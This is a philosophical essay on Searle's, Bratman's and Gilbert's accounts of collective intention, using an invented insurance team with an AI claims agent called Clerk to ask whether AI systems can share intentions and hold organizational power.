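# Searle, Bratman and Gilbert on collective intention, and whether AI systems can take part

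## Intending together, individualism and power

Collective intention is whatever makes it true that people intend something together, whether that is singing a duet, painting a house or running a company. Philosophers of action study it to understand what goes on in people who act together, and philosophers of society study it to understand what institutions consist of. The modern discussion took shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s. John Searle, who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, Michael Bratman of Stanford University, and Margaret Gilbert of the University of California, Irvine, have done much to set its terms. Chant, Hindriks and Preyer, in *Beyond the Big Four and the Big Five*, rank them with the Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela as the four most influential theorists in the field. Searle, Bratman and Gilbert offer rival analyses, but each tries to explain how people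 can intend something together without supposing that the group has a mind of its own.

Their answers also bear on who holds power in an organization. That question has become harder now that some organizations give roles to AI systems as well as people.

### The runners and the dancers

Discussions of collective intention usually start with an example from Searle's *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990). People are sitting on the grass in various parts of a park when it starts to rain, and they all run to a shelter in the middle. Each has the intention "I am running to the shelter", and has it independently of what the others intend or do. Now suppose the same people are a corps de ballet performing outdoors, and the choreography calls for them all to converge on one spot. Searle allows that the bodily movements in the two cases may be indistinguishable, but only the dancers are doing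 something together.

Since the people and their movements are the same in both cases, Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, concludes that the difference must lie in what the people intend, or perhaps in some other attitude of theirs. Searle locates it in their intentions. Each dancer also intends to run to the shelter, but that intention derives from another, which the dancer would express as "we are performing this part of the piece." When people run from the rain, nobody aims for everyone to reach the shelter, but they all arrive because each of them separately wants to stay dry.

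Not everyone accepts the step from "something differs" to "an inner state differs". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* notes that philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe explain intention through intentional action rather than starting from a mental state. It also raises a possible counterexample, in which many people pursuing their own projects may together cause severe environmental damage that nobody intends under any description. This counts against Searle only if the polluters act together in the sense that the dancers do, which is doubtful, since they seem no more closely connected than the people running from the rain.

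Searle, Bratman and Gilbert all give intention the central place. An intention is a state of being settled on doing or bringing about something, which guides later planning and action. Desire doesn't require being settled, so someone can want to spend next month in Boston and also want to spend it in Paris, but cannot sensibly intend both. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, illustrates how intentions guide planning with a trip to Boston. Someone who plans to visit a sister there next month has reason to buy a plane ticket to Boston and reason not to buy one to Paris. The plan is partial, so the traveler can decide later how to get from the airport to the sister's house. A traveler who never bought the ticket but still claimed to be going would be open to criticism as irrational.

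### A sum of intentions is not enough

People do not intend something together merely because each of them intends it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013), two people both intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow, but it does not follow that they intend to visit it together. The sentence "we intend to visit the Taj Mahal" can describe either situation. Ludwig calls the two readings distributive (each of us intends it) and collective (we intend it jointly).

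Common knowledge is not enough to close the gap. Something is common knowledge among people when each of them knows it, each knows that the others know it, and so on. The two visitors may have common knowledge of each other's plans and still go as two separate tourists.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* retells an example of Gilbert's that is closer to organizations. A company sets up one committee to write an office dress code and another to assess its new phone system, and by coincidence the two committees have the same members. Every member thinks spandex unsuitable for the office, and this is common knowledge among them. The dress code committee may well hold that view as a committee, but the phone committee has no view on spandex. The members' opinions and their knowledge of one another's opinions are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain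 the difference. The example concerns belief, but it carries over to intention easily enough, because the same people can belong to two groups with different intentions. The philosopher Angelo Corlett has criticized examples of this sort and defended a simple summing account, but most theorists side with Gilbert.

Summing members' views can also fail when no member holds the view we ascribe to the group. A group of politicians under pressure from constituents may vote for a ban that none of them personally believes in, and we would still say that the group supports it.

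Even if collective intention is more than the sum of individual intentions, most philosophers are reluctant to say that the group itself intends. Intentions belong to minds, and each person has his or her own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry reports several grounds for this view. Some philosophers argue that an intention is a feature of a particular brain, and that people walking together still have separate brains. Others hold that what a person intends cannot depend on anything outside that person's mind. A further argument is that only my own intentions can commit me to a course of action, while yours can at most give me something to take into account. The English philosopher R. G. Collingwood expressed the general idea in *The New Leviathan* (1942), where he wrote that a society "has no will but the will of its members".

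The entry calls the tension between these two convictions the Central Problem. If a collective intention is not just a sum of individual intentions, yet every intention belongs to some individual, it is unclear where the extra element comes from. But even if people's intentions don't simply add up to a collective intention, ordinary intentions could still compose one if they had the right contents and stood in the right relations, as bricks can compose a house when arranged in the right way.

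### Three strengths of individualism

Individualism, in this debate, is the view that collective intention requires only individuals and their relations. Writers use the word for claims of quite different strength, and conflating them causes much confusion. The weakest claim is that there is no group mind. Two other claims are stronger, and one can hold either without the other. The first is that the collective state lies wholly in individual heads, so whether someone has it depends only on that person's own mind. The second is that the collective state reduces to individual intentions of the kind people have when they act alone.

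Searle, Bratman and Gilbert all accept that there is no group mind. Searle holds that the collective state lies wholly in individual heads but denies that it reduces to ordinary intentions. Bratman builds it out of ordinary intentions but spreads it over several people and the relations between them. The denial of a group mind is the only individualist claim that Gilbert clearly accepts, so it is disputed whether she is an individualist at all.

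Commentators disagree about how individualistic Gilbert's theory is. She calls people who have jointly committed themselves a "plural subject". In *Joint Commitment* (2015), she explains that the term does not imply that a new center of consciousness arises. She also argues there that social theory must go beyond what she calls the singularist scheme, a vocabulary limited to the personal attitudes of single human beings, such as their intentions and beliefs. Chant and colleagues take her to be saying that the parties form a whole that cannot be reduced to its members, and Sheehy, in *Plural Subject Theory*, classes her as a realist about groups. Baxter, in *Social Complexes and Aspects* (2018), looks for a middle way between individualism and holism, using her plural subjects as his test case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* suggest that her talk of plural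 subjects is best understood as a claim about the special rights and obligations between people who act together, and not as a claim about what exists. Williams, in *Against Atomic Individualism in Plural Subject Theory*, objects that her theory is still too individualistic. Much of this disagreement depends on which individualism the commentator has in mind. Gilbert posits no extra mind, but she rejects the idea that concepts suited to describing one person at a time are enough to describe people together.

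### Content, mode and subject

The accounts also differ on whether the collective part of a collective intention is its content, its mode or its subject. In "we intend to visit the Taj Mahal", the content is the visit, the mode is the kind of attitude (intending, as opposed to hoping or fearing), and the subject is whoever has the attitude, here "we". Schmid (2017) sorts the field this way in *The subject of "We intend"*. Bratman puts the collective element in the content, since each person has an ordinary intention that *we* do something. Searle puts it in the mode, since on his view each person does a special kind of intending. Gilbert puts it in the subject, so the people intend together.

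Each account faces an objection. Against content accounts, critics argue that people can intend only their own actions. I cannot perform our visit and neither can you, so it is unclear how either of us could intend it. Bratman's reply depends on how the two intentions sustain each other. Subject accounts avoid this difficulty, because if the action is ours, the intention can be ours as well. But when two people go for a walk, subject accounts seem to add a third party, "the we", to the two walkers. Mode accounts are meant to avoid both objections by keeping the intention in each individual while changing its form. Schmid doubts that they succeed. He argues that the special mode really changes who is doing the intending, which makes the mode account a subject account.

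The worry about a third party is weaker than it first appears. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, separates two ideas that the word "subject" tends to blur. One is that a single mental state could have two or more subjects, much as siblings share a parent. The other is that individuals could make up an aggregate that has the intention. Only the second adds a further subject to the two walkers. It is also the idea behind group agents, organized groups said to have aims and to act in their own right. Gilbert's talk of several people who together are the subject of one intention fits the first idea better.

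### From intention to power

Power here means the ability to get others to act, or to settle what happens to them. A person can have it without using it, as a manager who could dismiss an employee has power over that employee even when not considering it. Authority is a recognized standing to decide for others or to direct them, and a person can have power without authority or authority without power. Gilbert's example is a robber with a gun who says "Give me your money!" The robber may well get the money, but lacks the standing to demand it. A supervisor whom everyone ignores has the standing to direct others but can't get them to act.

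A theory of collective intention bears on power because it has implications for where an organization's decisions come from. If there is no group mind, then an insurer's refusal of a claim must come from the intentions of the people who act for it, and its power over the claimant seems to lie with them. If they all stopped going along, the insurer would lose that power. Searle and Tuomela have argued something similar about institutions such as money, which they think depend at least partly on people's collective attitudes. So it seems that an account of who takes part in a collective intention should also be an account of who holds the power. A participant here is someone whose own states or commitments help to make up the collective intention, as opposed to a tool that the participants use or a condition that has to be in place.

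The inference needs more support. *Shared Agency* describes a graduate student whose physics funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The student does the research, teaches the engineers, pays the mortgage and does not care about the space race. Many employees likewise work without caring about their employer's aims. The people who do much of an organization's work may not share the intention behind it, and they may have very little say in what it does.

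Bratman (2008), *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, deals with small groups without unequal authority, such as two people singing a duet or friends walking together. It leaves out an orchestra with a conductor and a school trip led by a teacher. An insurance company is more like the school trip. Leezenberg (2011) complains that analytic philosophers of society tacitly assume consensus, so it is unclear what they would say about illegitimate authority or struggles over power, though he credits Searle with being more explicit than others about his assumptions. The complaint is fair to the cases the theories start from, but it leaves open whether the theories can be extended to groups with a boss.

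In an invented example, Ana heads the claims team at an insurer, and Ben handles claims. They work with an AI agent called Clerk. An AI agent is an AI system, today usually built on a large language model, that uses tools to pursue tasks over many steps. Clerk decides payments up to $10,000 and drafts the rules that Ben applies. Of the 400 claims that arrive each month, Clerk settles 300 and Ben settles 100. Ana can switch Clerk off but has not overruled it for a year. The team is a small example of a mixed organization, in which both people and AI agents carry out roles.

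Ana has authority over the team, and she has power over Clerk as long as the switch works. The year without an overruling does not show that she has lost that power. She may have been checking Clerk's decisions and agreeing with them, or she may have stopped looking, and the record would be the same either way. Clerk's output directly determines what happens to 300 claimants and affects the other 100 through the rules that Ben follows.

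Is that Clerk's power, or the power of the people who use it? The park example applies here, because the month's claims would look the same on paper whether Ana, Ben and Clerk settled them together or Ana and Ben settled them with a very capable instrument. If Clerk is only an instrument, the 300 decisions belong to people, including people who never read them. If it is a participant, some of the insurer's power is Clerk's, by the same reasoning that placed that power with the insurer's participants. For Searle, the answer would depend on whether Clerk has a mind that can intend anything; for Bratman, on how its plans connect with Ana's and Ben's; and for Gilbert, on whether it can make a joint commitment with them.

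## Searle's we-intentions and the objection that machines have no minds

Searle's view of Clerk follows from his view of what goes on in each person's mind when people act together. He set that out in his 1990 paper on we-intentions, partly by arguing against Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller's 1988 analysis of them. A we-intention has the form "we intend", but it belongs to one person, who has it as a participant in what a group does. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had used the term earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on collective intentionality, he too placed we-intentions in individuals and saw no need for a group mind.

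On Tuomela and Miller's analysis, a person we-intends to do something with others if the person intends to do his or her own part, believes that the others will do theirs, and believes that everyone involved mutually believes that the opportunity exists. For example, when two people are about to move a sofa, each intends to lift one end, expects the other person to lift the other end, and assumes that they both think the stairs are wide enough. These are all ordinary intentions and beliefs, so if the analysis is right, we-intentions are not a new kind of mental state.

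### The business-school graduates

Searle's counterexample is a class of business-school graduates who have learned Adam Smith's invisible-hand theory that people who look after their own interests end up benefiting everybody. Each graduate concludes that the best way to help humanity is to be selfish, intends to help in that way, and knows that the others think the same. Tieffenbach, in *Invisible-hand explanations* (2013), points out that the graduates share an ultimate goal and know one another's intentions, yet each helps humanity individually. They still seem to meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions, because each intends to do a part in helping humanity, expects the others to do theirs, and believes that they all expect the method to work.

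Searle contrasts these graduates with a second class, who make a pact on graduation day to help humanity by each pursuing their own selfish interests. The two classes may then behave in the same way, but only the second acts collectively. This pair of cases is harder for reductive accounts to explain than the park example, because the graduates, unlike the people running from the rain, share an aim even without the pact.

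Tuomela and Miller might reply that members of the first class are not doing "their part" of anything, since a part belongs to a joint action and there is no joint action here. Searle answers with a dilemma. If "my part" means my part in what we intend to do together, the first class no longer qualifies as having a we-intention, but the analysis is circular because it uses a we-intention to explain we-intentions. If "my part" just means something that contributes to the result, the analysis is no longer circular, but the first class qualifies again.

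Tuomela later said that he never meant to reduce we-intentions to anything else, only to show what having one involves. That answers the charge of circularity, but it also concedes Searle's main point. Other philosophers have looked for a sense of "together" that doesn't involve intention. Petersson (2008), in *Collectivity and Circularity*, proposes a purely causal notion of collectivity, explained through dispositions and causal agency, and argues that people who act together need no stronger notion. Ludwig reaches a similar notion through grammar. He says that "we sang the national anthem", on its collective reading, reports one event of which each of us, and nobody else, was an agent. This analysis doesn't refer to anyone's intentions. Two neighbors who play loud music on the same night may wake a baby together in this sense without either meaning to.

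The graduates are still a problem for these proposals, because even without a pact they are aiming at something they will bring about between them. Seumas Miller has a better answer. Tsohatzidis (2007), in his introduction to *Intentional Acts and Institutional Facts*, explains that Miller analyzes joint action through individual actions that depend on one another, an end that each person has individually, and mutual beliefs about all this. If each graduate would be selfish whatever the others did, their actions don't depend on one another, so they aren't acting jointly. But Tieffenbach describes the graduates' intentions as interdependent, and on that version Miller would seem to have to count the first class as acting together too.

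Searle concludes that we-intentions are primitive, meaning that no set of I-intentions, even with beliefs added, amounts to a we-intention. His example defeats the analysis he was criticizing, but it doesn't show that every other analysis will fail. Bratman's, for instance, has conditions that the graduates without a pact do not obviously meet.

### A collective end by singular means

Even a primitive we-intention has to lead individuals to perform particular actions. In Searle's football example, no player can carry out a pass play alone. A player who blocks an opponent does so *as part of* the team's pass play, so his intention to block derives from the we-intention to carry out the play.

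To explain how the two fit together, Searle starts from the intentions of people acting alone. He thinks an intention is partly about itself. If I want a friend to get a parcel, I get what I want however it arrives, but if I intend to deliver it, I succeed only if that intention leads me to deliver it. Someone who intends to fire a gun by pulling the trigger therefore intends that this intention cause the trigger to move, and that the trigger's movement cause the gun to fire. If the person bumps the trigger while reaching into a drawer for scissors, the gun fires but the intention has not been carried out.

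Searle's example of collective intention is two cooks, Jones and Smith, making a hollandaise sauce. Jones stirs while Smith pours. It is not enough that Jones intends to stir and Smith intends to pour, because Jones might simply notice Smith pouring and take the chance to stir. Nor is it enough that each also intends that the sauce get mixed, since each might be taking advantage of the other. Searle then tries giving each cook only a collective intention that the sauce be mixed, but that leaves out what Jones personally has to do, so it is unclear how the intention could move Jones's arm. He also considers whether the content of the collective intention might include causing a further, individual intention in each cook. But a cook who intends that they make a sauce does not normally intend to acquire more intentions.

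His own proposal is that each cook has a single intention with a collective end and a singular means. Ludwig's paper sets out the notation, which for Jones comes to this:

*collective B by means of singular A (this intention causes: A, the ingredients are stirred, which causes: B, the sauce is mixed)*

Smith's intention is the same except that A is the pouring. The brackets hold the content of the intention, and the words before them show what type of intention it is. "Collective" appears only outside the brackets, because Searle thinks I can cause only my own performance. Jones intends to stir as a way of achieving a goal the two of them share, but does not intend to make Smith pour.

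In his later work Searle adds that each person must believe that the other has an intention with the same collective end. Wilby, in *Subject, Mode and Content in "We-Intentions"*, reports Searle's example of two people starting a car, one of whom pushes while the other lets out the clutch. The person pushing believes that the driver is also trying to start the engine, but this belief accompanies the intention and is not part of its content.

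Searle also thinks that all of this depends on what he calls the Background, a set of mental capacities that are not themselves thoughts about anything. For collective action, the Background has to include a sense of other people as possible cooperators. When I stop a stranger to ask for directions, I treat the stranger as someone who could help me, without first concluding that they are. This lets Searle avoid a difficulty about mutual belief. If I lift my end of the sofa only because I think you will lift yours, and you lift yours only because you think I will lift mine, then each of us seems to need a belief about the other's belief, and a belief about that, without end. A basic readiness to cooperate doesn't require this endless series of beliefs. Searle's account may also fit young children better, since some psychologists think that children share intentions before they can represent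 what other people think.

### With nobody there

Searle sets two conditions on any account of collective intention. The first, which Bratman and Gilbert also accept, is that there is no group mind. The second is that the structure of a person's intentionality must not depend on whether the person is right about what is going on. Intentionality is the philosophers' word for the way mental states, such as beliefs, fears and hopes as well as intentions, are *about* things. On this condition, all intentionality, including the collective kind, must be possible for a brain in a vat, a brain kept alive in a tank and fed the experiences of an ordinary life.

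On Searle's view, one person can we-intend with nobody else there. Suppose I think you are helping me push a car, but I am hallucinating you. I still have a we-intention. I am wrong about the world, and also about what I am doing, because I took myself to be pushing as part of *our* pushing. But there is no collective intention, since no group of people intends anything together.

Meijers, in *Social Reality, Relations and Searle's Ontological Individualism*, finds Searle's idea of a we-intention held by an individual unintelligible. He distinguishes "I intend to do it" and "I intend that we do it", which have an individual subject, from "we intend to do it", which has a plural one. Searle wants the third kind of intention to have an individual subject, so that a single person could have the intention "we intend to perform an opera", which Meijers considers absurd. He suggests that Searle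 is drawn to this view partly because he worries about ending up with a group mind, and that he overlooks another possibility, that people stand in relations to one another. Schmid, in *Overcoming the "Cartesian Brainwash"* (2009), similarly thinks that fear of the group mind pushed most philosophers in the early debate into individualism.

The opera example seems less absurd if we think of the singer as mistaken. A singer whose colleagues were all convincing holograms would be in the same frame of mind as a singer in a real cast, and would naturally express it as "we are performing an opera". The sentence would be false, but that doesn't show that the singer lacks the state of mind. Searle only has to deny that this state is enough to make it true that several people intend something. However, he doesn't always distinguish one person's having a we-intention from several people's sharing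 one. Meijers quotes his definition, "any fact involving collective intentionality is a social fact", by which a lone brain in a vat could apparently create a social fact. *Searle and Collective Intentionality* raises a related objection, that Searle's internalism makes social facts private, although we normally rely on public evidence to tell whether they obtain. Searle should say that a social fact requires a we-intention that people actually share.

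Meijers has another objection that is harder to answer. When people jointly accept a view, each gains the right to correct a member who departs from it. In *Can collective intentionality be individualized?* (2003), Meijers argues that an internalist account cannot capture this normative side of social life. It is hard to see how my state of mind could give me a claim on you if I would have been in the same state had you never existed. The best reply is that the claim comes from something else, such as a mutual promise. That may be right, but it means that the pact gives the business-school graduates claims on each other that we-intentions alone could not explain. Gilbert thinks that acting together requires some sort of prior agreement in any case, and that Searle's conditions are therefore not sufficient.

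### What makes an intention collective, and what makes it match

Wilby considers three things "collective" could mean in Searle's formula and finds a problem with each. The first is that a collective intention aims at doing one's part in a joint action. But Searle's park example shows that the same movements can be joint or separate depending on the intentions behind them, so joint action cannot be used to explain collective intention. The second is that a collective intention is an ordinary intention plus a belief that someone else has a matching one. If neither the intention nor the belief mentions collectivity, nothing connects the two people, who could be in different countries. The third is that we-intending is a distinct kind of attitude. But on Searle's view an intention refers to itself, so the word "collective" would return in its content. Searle must also explain how this kind of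 attitude differs from ordinary intending. He usually distinguishes attitudes by their direction of fit, meaning whether the attitude is supposed to match the world, as with beliefs, or the world is supposed to match the attitude, as with intentions. Both kinds of intending have the same direction of fit.

Wilby prefers a mental state with two subjects, each partly controlling the other's share in it, which means giving up the vat condition. Searle can reply without giving it up. He treats desires and intentions as different kinds of attitude, although they also have the same direction of fit, and he could say that a we-intention differs from an I-intention in the reasoning it starts. Someone with a we-intention asks what *we* should do, and then works out what *I* should do as a result. This account is reasonable but awkward for Searle's view of machines, because a program might reproduce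 a role in reasoning.

Other critics say that calling we-intentions primitive explains nothing. Zaibert (2003), in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, goes further and argues that they don't fit Searle's own philosophy of mind, which holds that people can intend only what they think they can accomplish. Nobody can intend that there be a beautiful day, for example. Searle's formula partly answers this worry, since it has each cook causing only what that cook does. Ludwig raises a different objection. Suppose you are pushing a car and a stranger comes to help. You acquire some new beliefs and accept the help, but Ludwig doubts that you switch to a different type of intending, and he knows of no language with a separate verb for it. Searle can reply that your intention does change, because you are now pursuing with someone else a goal you had been pursuing alone. Ludwig could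 accept that, but he would say the change is in what you intend, not in the type of intending.

The most troublesome gap in Searle's account concerns how one person's we-intention has to relate to another's. In an example of Ludwig's, Jules, Jim and Jill are inmates of widely separated institutions for the criminally insane. Each dreams that an angel has recruited them for a secret mission to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge with partners whose identities must stay hidden in case of capture. They escape, plant explosives on different parts of the bridge and happen to set them off at about the same time. Their intentions match as Searle's formula requires, and together the explosions destroy the bridge. But the three didn't intentionally destroy it together, because it was only luck that the partners each had imagined turned out to exist.

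Searle could accept this and add that two people *share* a we-intention only if either each has one because of some real contact between them, or they have common knowledge of each other's intentions. He would not then have to analyze we-intentions as I-intentions plus beliefs, because the condition would apply only to sharing a we-intention, not to having one. A lone brain in a vat could still have a we-intention. But the collective intention would no longer be wholly in individual heads, even though each we-intention would be. I think Searle should accept this consequence, since without some such condition his account covers what participants have in mind but not when they are intending together.

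### The argument against Clerk

Searle's best-known argument about computers is in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), published ten years before his paper on collective intentions. Together the two papers give an argument that Clerk cannot take part in any collective intention. To take part, Clerk would need a we-intention, and only something with original intentionality can have one. Running a program doesn't give a system original intentionality, and Clerk has no other source of it. It would follow that Clerk has no we-intentions, however well it handles claims.

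Original intentionality does not depend on how anyone interprets it. Ben's belief that a claim is fraudulent is about the claim whether or not anybody interprets it that way. The word "fraudulent" on a form is about something only because people use it to mean something, so its intentionality is derived. Meijers describes Searle as holding that minds transfer meaning to sounds, marks and objects that have none of their own. For Searle, the intentionality of a computer's output is also derived.

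Someone who wants to include Clerk might reject the requirement that every participant have a we-intention. Sellars allowed that a group can intend something even if some members do not intend to do their share. But he was thinking of members who disagree, and they are still able to intend. He also added that the less a person shares of a group's intentions and beliefs, the harder it is to count that person as "one of us". If Searle is right about machines, Clerk shares none of them. So the requirement looks reasonable within Searle's theory, though someone with a different theory might not accept it.

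### The Chinese room

Searle argues against computer understanding with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. People outside pass him slips of paper with Chinese characters on them, and he follows a rulebook in English to match the characters by shape and copy out others in response. His replies convince the people outside that they are corresponding with a fluent speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. According to Searle, a computer running a program is in the same position, since it too manipulates symbols only by their form. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

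Better performance by newer systems doesn't weaken Searle's argument, because he assumes from the start that the answers are flawless. Training language models instead of writing their rules by hand doesn't weaken it either, because where the rule book came from makes no difference to the man in the room.

The most common reply is that the man is only a part of the system. Perhaps the whole system understands Chinese although he doesn't, much as I understand English although no single neuron in my brain does. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system is inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics think this just assumes that any understanding in the man's head must be his own, when there might be a second source of understanding there that he can't access. I think the critics are right that the experiment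 doesn't rule this out, though it does illustrate that a person can follow the rules without coming to understand Chinese.

Other philosophers attribute the room's lack of understanding to its isolation. If the program controlled a robot with cameras and arms, its symbols might come to be about the things it saw and handled. Clerk is a bit like this robot, because it reads documents and sends payments. Searle replies that the man in the room would just receive more symbols, some of which happened to come from a camera. He would find it hard to give up this reply, because under his vat condition a brain in a vat has all the intentionality we have, though it has no body and has never met anyone. He therefore can't object that Clerk has no body or has never met a claimant. If Clerk lacks something that a brain in a vat has, the lack must be internal.

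Searle thinks Clerk lacks whatever in the brain causes minds. He regards human beings as machines of a sort and allows that an artificial system could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he never identified those powers. So the Chinese room supports only the claim that running the right program does not guarantee Clerk a we-intention. To conclude that Clerk cannot have one, we would also need to know that computer hardware lacks the relevant powers, which the thought experiment does not establish.

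### Do language models have goals and beliefs of their own?

Philosophers who think that language models have real mental states usually start from what the models do. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the view that sophisticated models have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They begin with everyday observations, such as that a model answered a question or made a suggestion, and argue that answering involves knowing, knowing involves believing, and acting involves intending. They reject the objection that a model is "just" predicting the next word, because humans can also be described at a low level without mentioning beliefs. They do not claim that the models are conscious.

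Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that they could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model therefore seems to have a state that is about the board and guides what it does. Searle could reply that the researchers, not the model, interpret the activity as a board. But that reply is weaker here than it is for marks on paper, because the activity tracks the position and affects the moves whether or not anyone has worked out how to read it.

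One objection is that a chatbot's apparent beliefs and goals change with the role its instructions give it. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we think of such a system as playing a character. On that view, a model that expresses a wish is like an actor speaking a line. The comparison settles little about original intentionality, because an actor also has beliefs and intentions of their own, and the question is whether the model has any. But it does give us a reason not to infer Clerk's intentions directly from its messages. If Clerk writes "we should pay this claim", the message is weak evidence of a we-intention, because language models are trained on writing in which people constantly use "we".

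Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, comes closer to Searle's own position. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) he argues that computation is probably not enough for consciousness, which he thinks depends on our nature as living organisms. Someone could accept this and still say that language models have beliefs. Searle can't easily separate consciousness from belief in this way because, as Ludwig explains, he accepts a "connection principle" that nothing is a mental state unless it is conscious or disposed, among other things, to produce a conscious state. On this principle, if Clerk could not be conscious, it would have no intentions either.

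Much of the disagreement is over the connection principle. Cappelen and Dever can grant that Clerk has no inner life and still count it as intending to pay a claim, but for Searle that is a contradiction. David Chalmers takes a middle position in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He uses the term "quasi-belief" for states that make a system interpretable as a believer, whether or not they are beliefs in the full sense. Clerk could clearly have quasi-intentions, but these would not satisfy Searle. I find the connection principle hard to accept in full, because we explain what people do by appeal to intentions without first asking whether the intentions could become conscious. But rejecting it means giving up one of Searle's main reasons for thinking that Clerk has no mind.

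Even if Clerk has intentions, it may have no we-intentions. Searle thinks we-intending is a separate capacity, biologically innate in humans and found in many other animals. He thinks it depends on a sense of others as possible cooperators. A system might pursue its own goals very effectively while treating the people around it only as features of its environment. But Searle's theory gives no reason to think the capacity could arise only through evolution. A test for it would have to distinguish a system that pursues the team's goal with Ana and Ben from one that merely predicts what they will do and acts on the prediction. Tests of how AI agents plan with others are relevant here, but Searle would say that no behavioral test could be conclusive.

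### Ben's we-intention

Ben can still have a we-intention that includes Clerk, because on Searle's account his state of mind doesn't depend on what Clerk is. He can intend, as a collective end, that the month's claims get settled, by means of settling his own hundred, and he can take it for granted that Clerk is working toward the same end. If Clerk has no mind, Ben is in much the same position as the person who hallucinates a helper. He has a real we-intention, but Clerk doesn't share it. The intention may still lead him to adjust his work to Clerk's, to cover for Clerk when it fails, and to feel let down when it ignores his notes.

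If Searle has convinced Ben that computers can't intend anything, Ben's we-intention with Clerk would disappear, though he might go on doing exactly the same work. Searle requires each participant to assume that the others are cooperating, and Ben can't sincerely assume this of something he believes is incapable of intending. But the Background sense of others as cooperators is not a belief, and it may survive Ben's change of mind about computers, so he could keep treating Clerk as a colleague while sincerely denying that it is one.

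Because one side can have a we-intention when the other does not, nobody can find out whether Clerk is a participant by asking Ben. If people in an organization say that they work *with* an AI system, and mean it, they are describing their own intentions. Likewise, if Clerk did have we-intentions, they would not depend on whether Ben thought of it as a colleague or a tool, although the two would not share an intention until Ben had a we-intention too.

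Ana and Ben can both we-intend, and they are in contact. Each thinks that the two of them and Clerk are getting through the month's claims together. They may share a we-intention even if both are wrong about Clerk. If Searle is right, there is a collective intention here with only two participants.

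## Bratman's shared intention

Bratman thinks that the ordinary intentions that guide a person's own plans are enough for people to intend something together, if they are connected in the right ways, so no special kind of intention is needed. Someone who hallucinates a helper can have a we-intention on Searle's account but cannot share an intention on Bratman's, because there is nobody to share it with. Szigeti, in *Review of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Agency*, mentions this as one of the advantages Bratman claims over Searle.

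### One person's plans

Bratman starts from a theory of how individuals plan. A traveler who plans to visit a sister in Boston leaves much of the trip open, partly because nobody can think through every detail in advance and partly because better information will turn up later. In Bratman's account, the traveler is still subject to three rational norms. *Means-end coherence* requires the traveler to work out in good time how to get to Boston. *Consistency* requires that all the traveler's plans could succeed together, as far as the traveler knows. *Stability* counts against reconsidering the trip when nothing has changed.

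Mere goals don't have to meet the same standards. Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, gives the example of someone who hopes for both a research fellowship and a visiting professorship in the same year. This person can aim at both, knowing it's impossible to hold both, and let the institutions decide the outcome. But it would be irrational to plan to take up both, because a plan treats the matter as settled.

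Some creatures have goals but make no plans. Bratman also allows that others may plan their own lives and be good at anticipating one another's moves, yet be unable to share intentions. So he claims only that, for planners who know enough about one another's minds, acting together requires "nothing fundamentally new", as quoted in the lecture notes *Joint Action Lecture 03*.

### Five building blocks

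Bratman first considers what a shared intention does in order to find out what it is. It helps people coordinate their actions and planning, and gives them a framework for bargaining. *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* illustrates this with two people who share an intention to cook dinner. They bring ingredients that go together and prepare them in the right order. They may have to bargain over what to cook, but they take for granted that they are cooking it together. Bratman looks for a set of ordinary intentions that would have these effects if each person planned rationally.

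Suppose you and I share an intention to travel to Boston together. To begin with, each of us intends that *we* travel there together, in a thin sense of "together" that covers two people who just happen to be on the same plane. My intention includes an intention to do what the trip requires of me, and it specifies who "we" are.

Ludwig's *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* gives an example which shows that intentions like these are not enough. Four people with apartments around a courtyard have each chosen the national anthem for an audition. Each knows that the other three have chosen it and practice at six with their windows open, but doesn't know that the others know the same about their neighbors. Each decides to join in at six so that the four of them will sing the anthem together. They do sing it together, but they don't do so together intentionally.

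Bratman therefore adds that each of us intends that we travel in part *by way of* the other's intention that we do so. He calls this interlocking. If I planned to throw you into the trunk of my car and drive to Boston, I would intend that we travel there together, but not by way of your intention.

Each of us must also intend that we make the trip by following subplans that mesh and by responding to each other in ways that keep the trip on course. Subplans are the more detailed plans that fill in a larger one, and they mesh when they could all succeed together. If I plan for us to fly and you plan for us to take the train, our subplans don't mesh, even though we agree on going to Boston. Our subplans can conflict like this at first, as long as each of us intends that we resolve the conflict.

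The two intentions also depend on each other. Other things being equal, mine will persist if yours does, and will lapse if yours lapses. This might be because the trip would be no fun alone, because neither of us could board the plane without the other's help, or because we have exchanged promises that oblige each of us to continue as long as the other does. Finally, all of this is largely out in the open, so each of us is in a position to know about it.

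Few travelers have anything so complicated consciously in mind. Bratman thinks their only conscious thought may be that they are going to Boston together. The rest can be dispositions, such as being ready to adjust to the other person's plans and to think "oh darn it!" if they fail to.

In 1993 Bratman gave a shorter version. On that version, you and I share an intention to do something if:

1. each of us intends that we do it;
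2. each of us intends that we do it because of, and in accordance with, both of these intentions and meshing subplans;
3. all this is common knowledge between us.

Both the earlier and later versions include interlocking and mesh. The later version adds responsiveness and interdependence, and it replaces the requirement of common knowledge with openness "to a large extent."

### How my plans come to include your luggage

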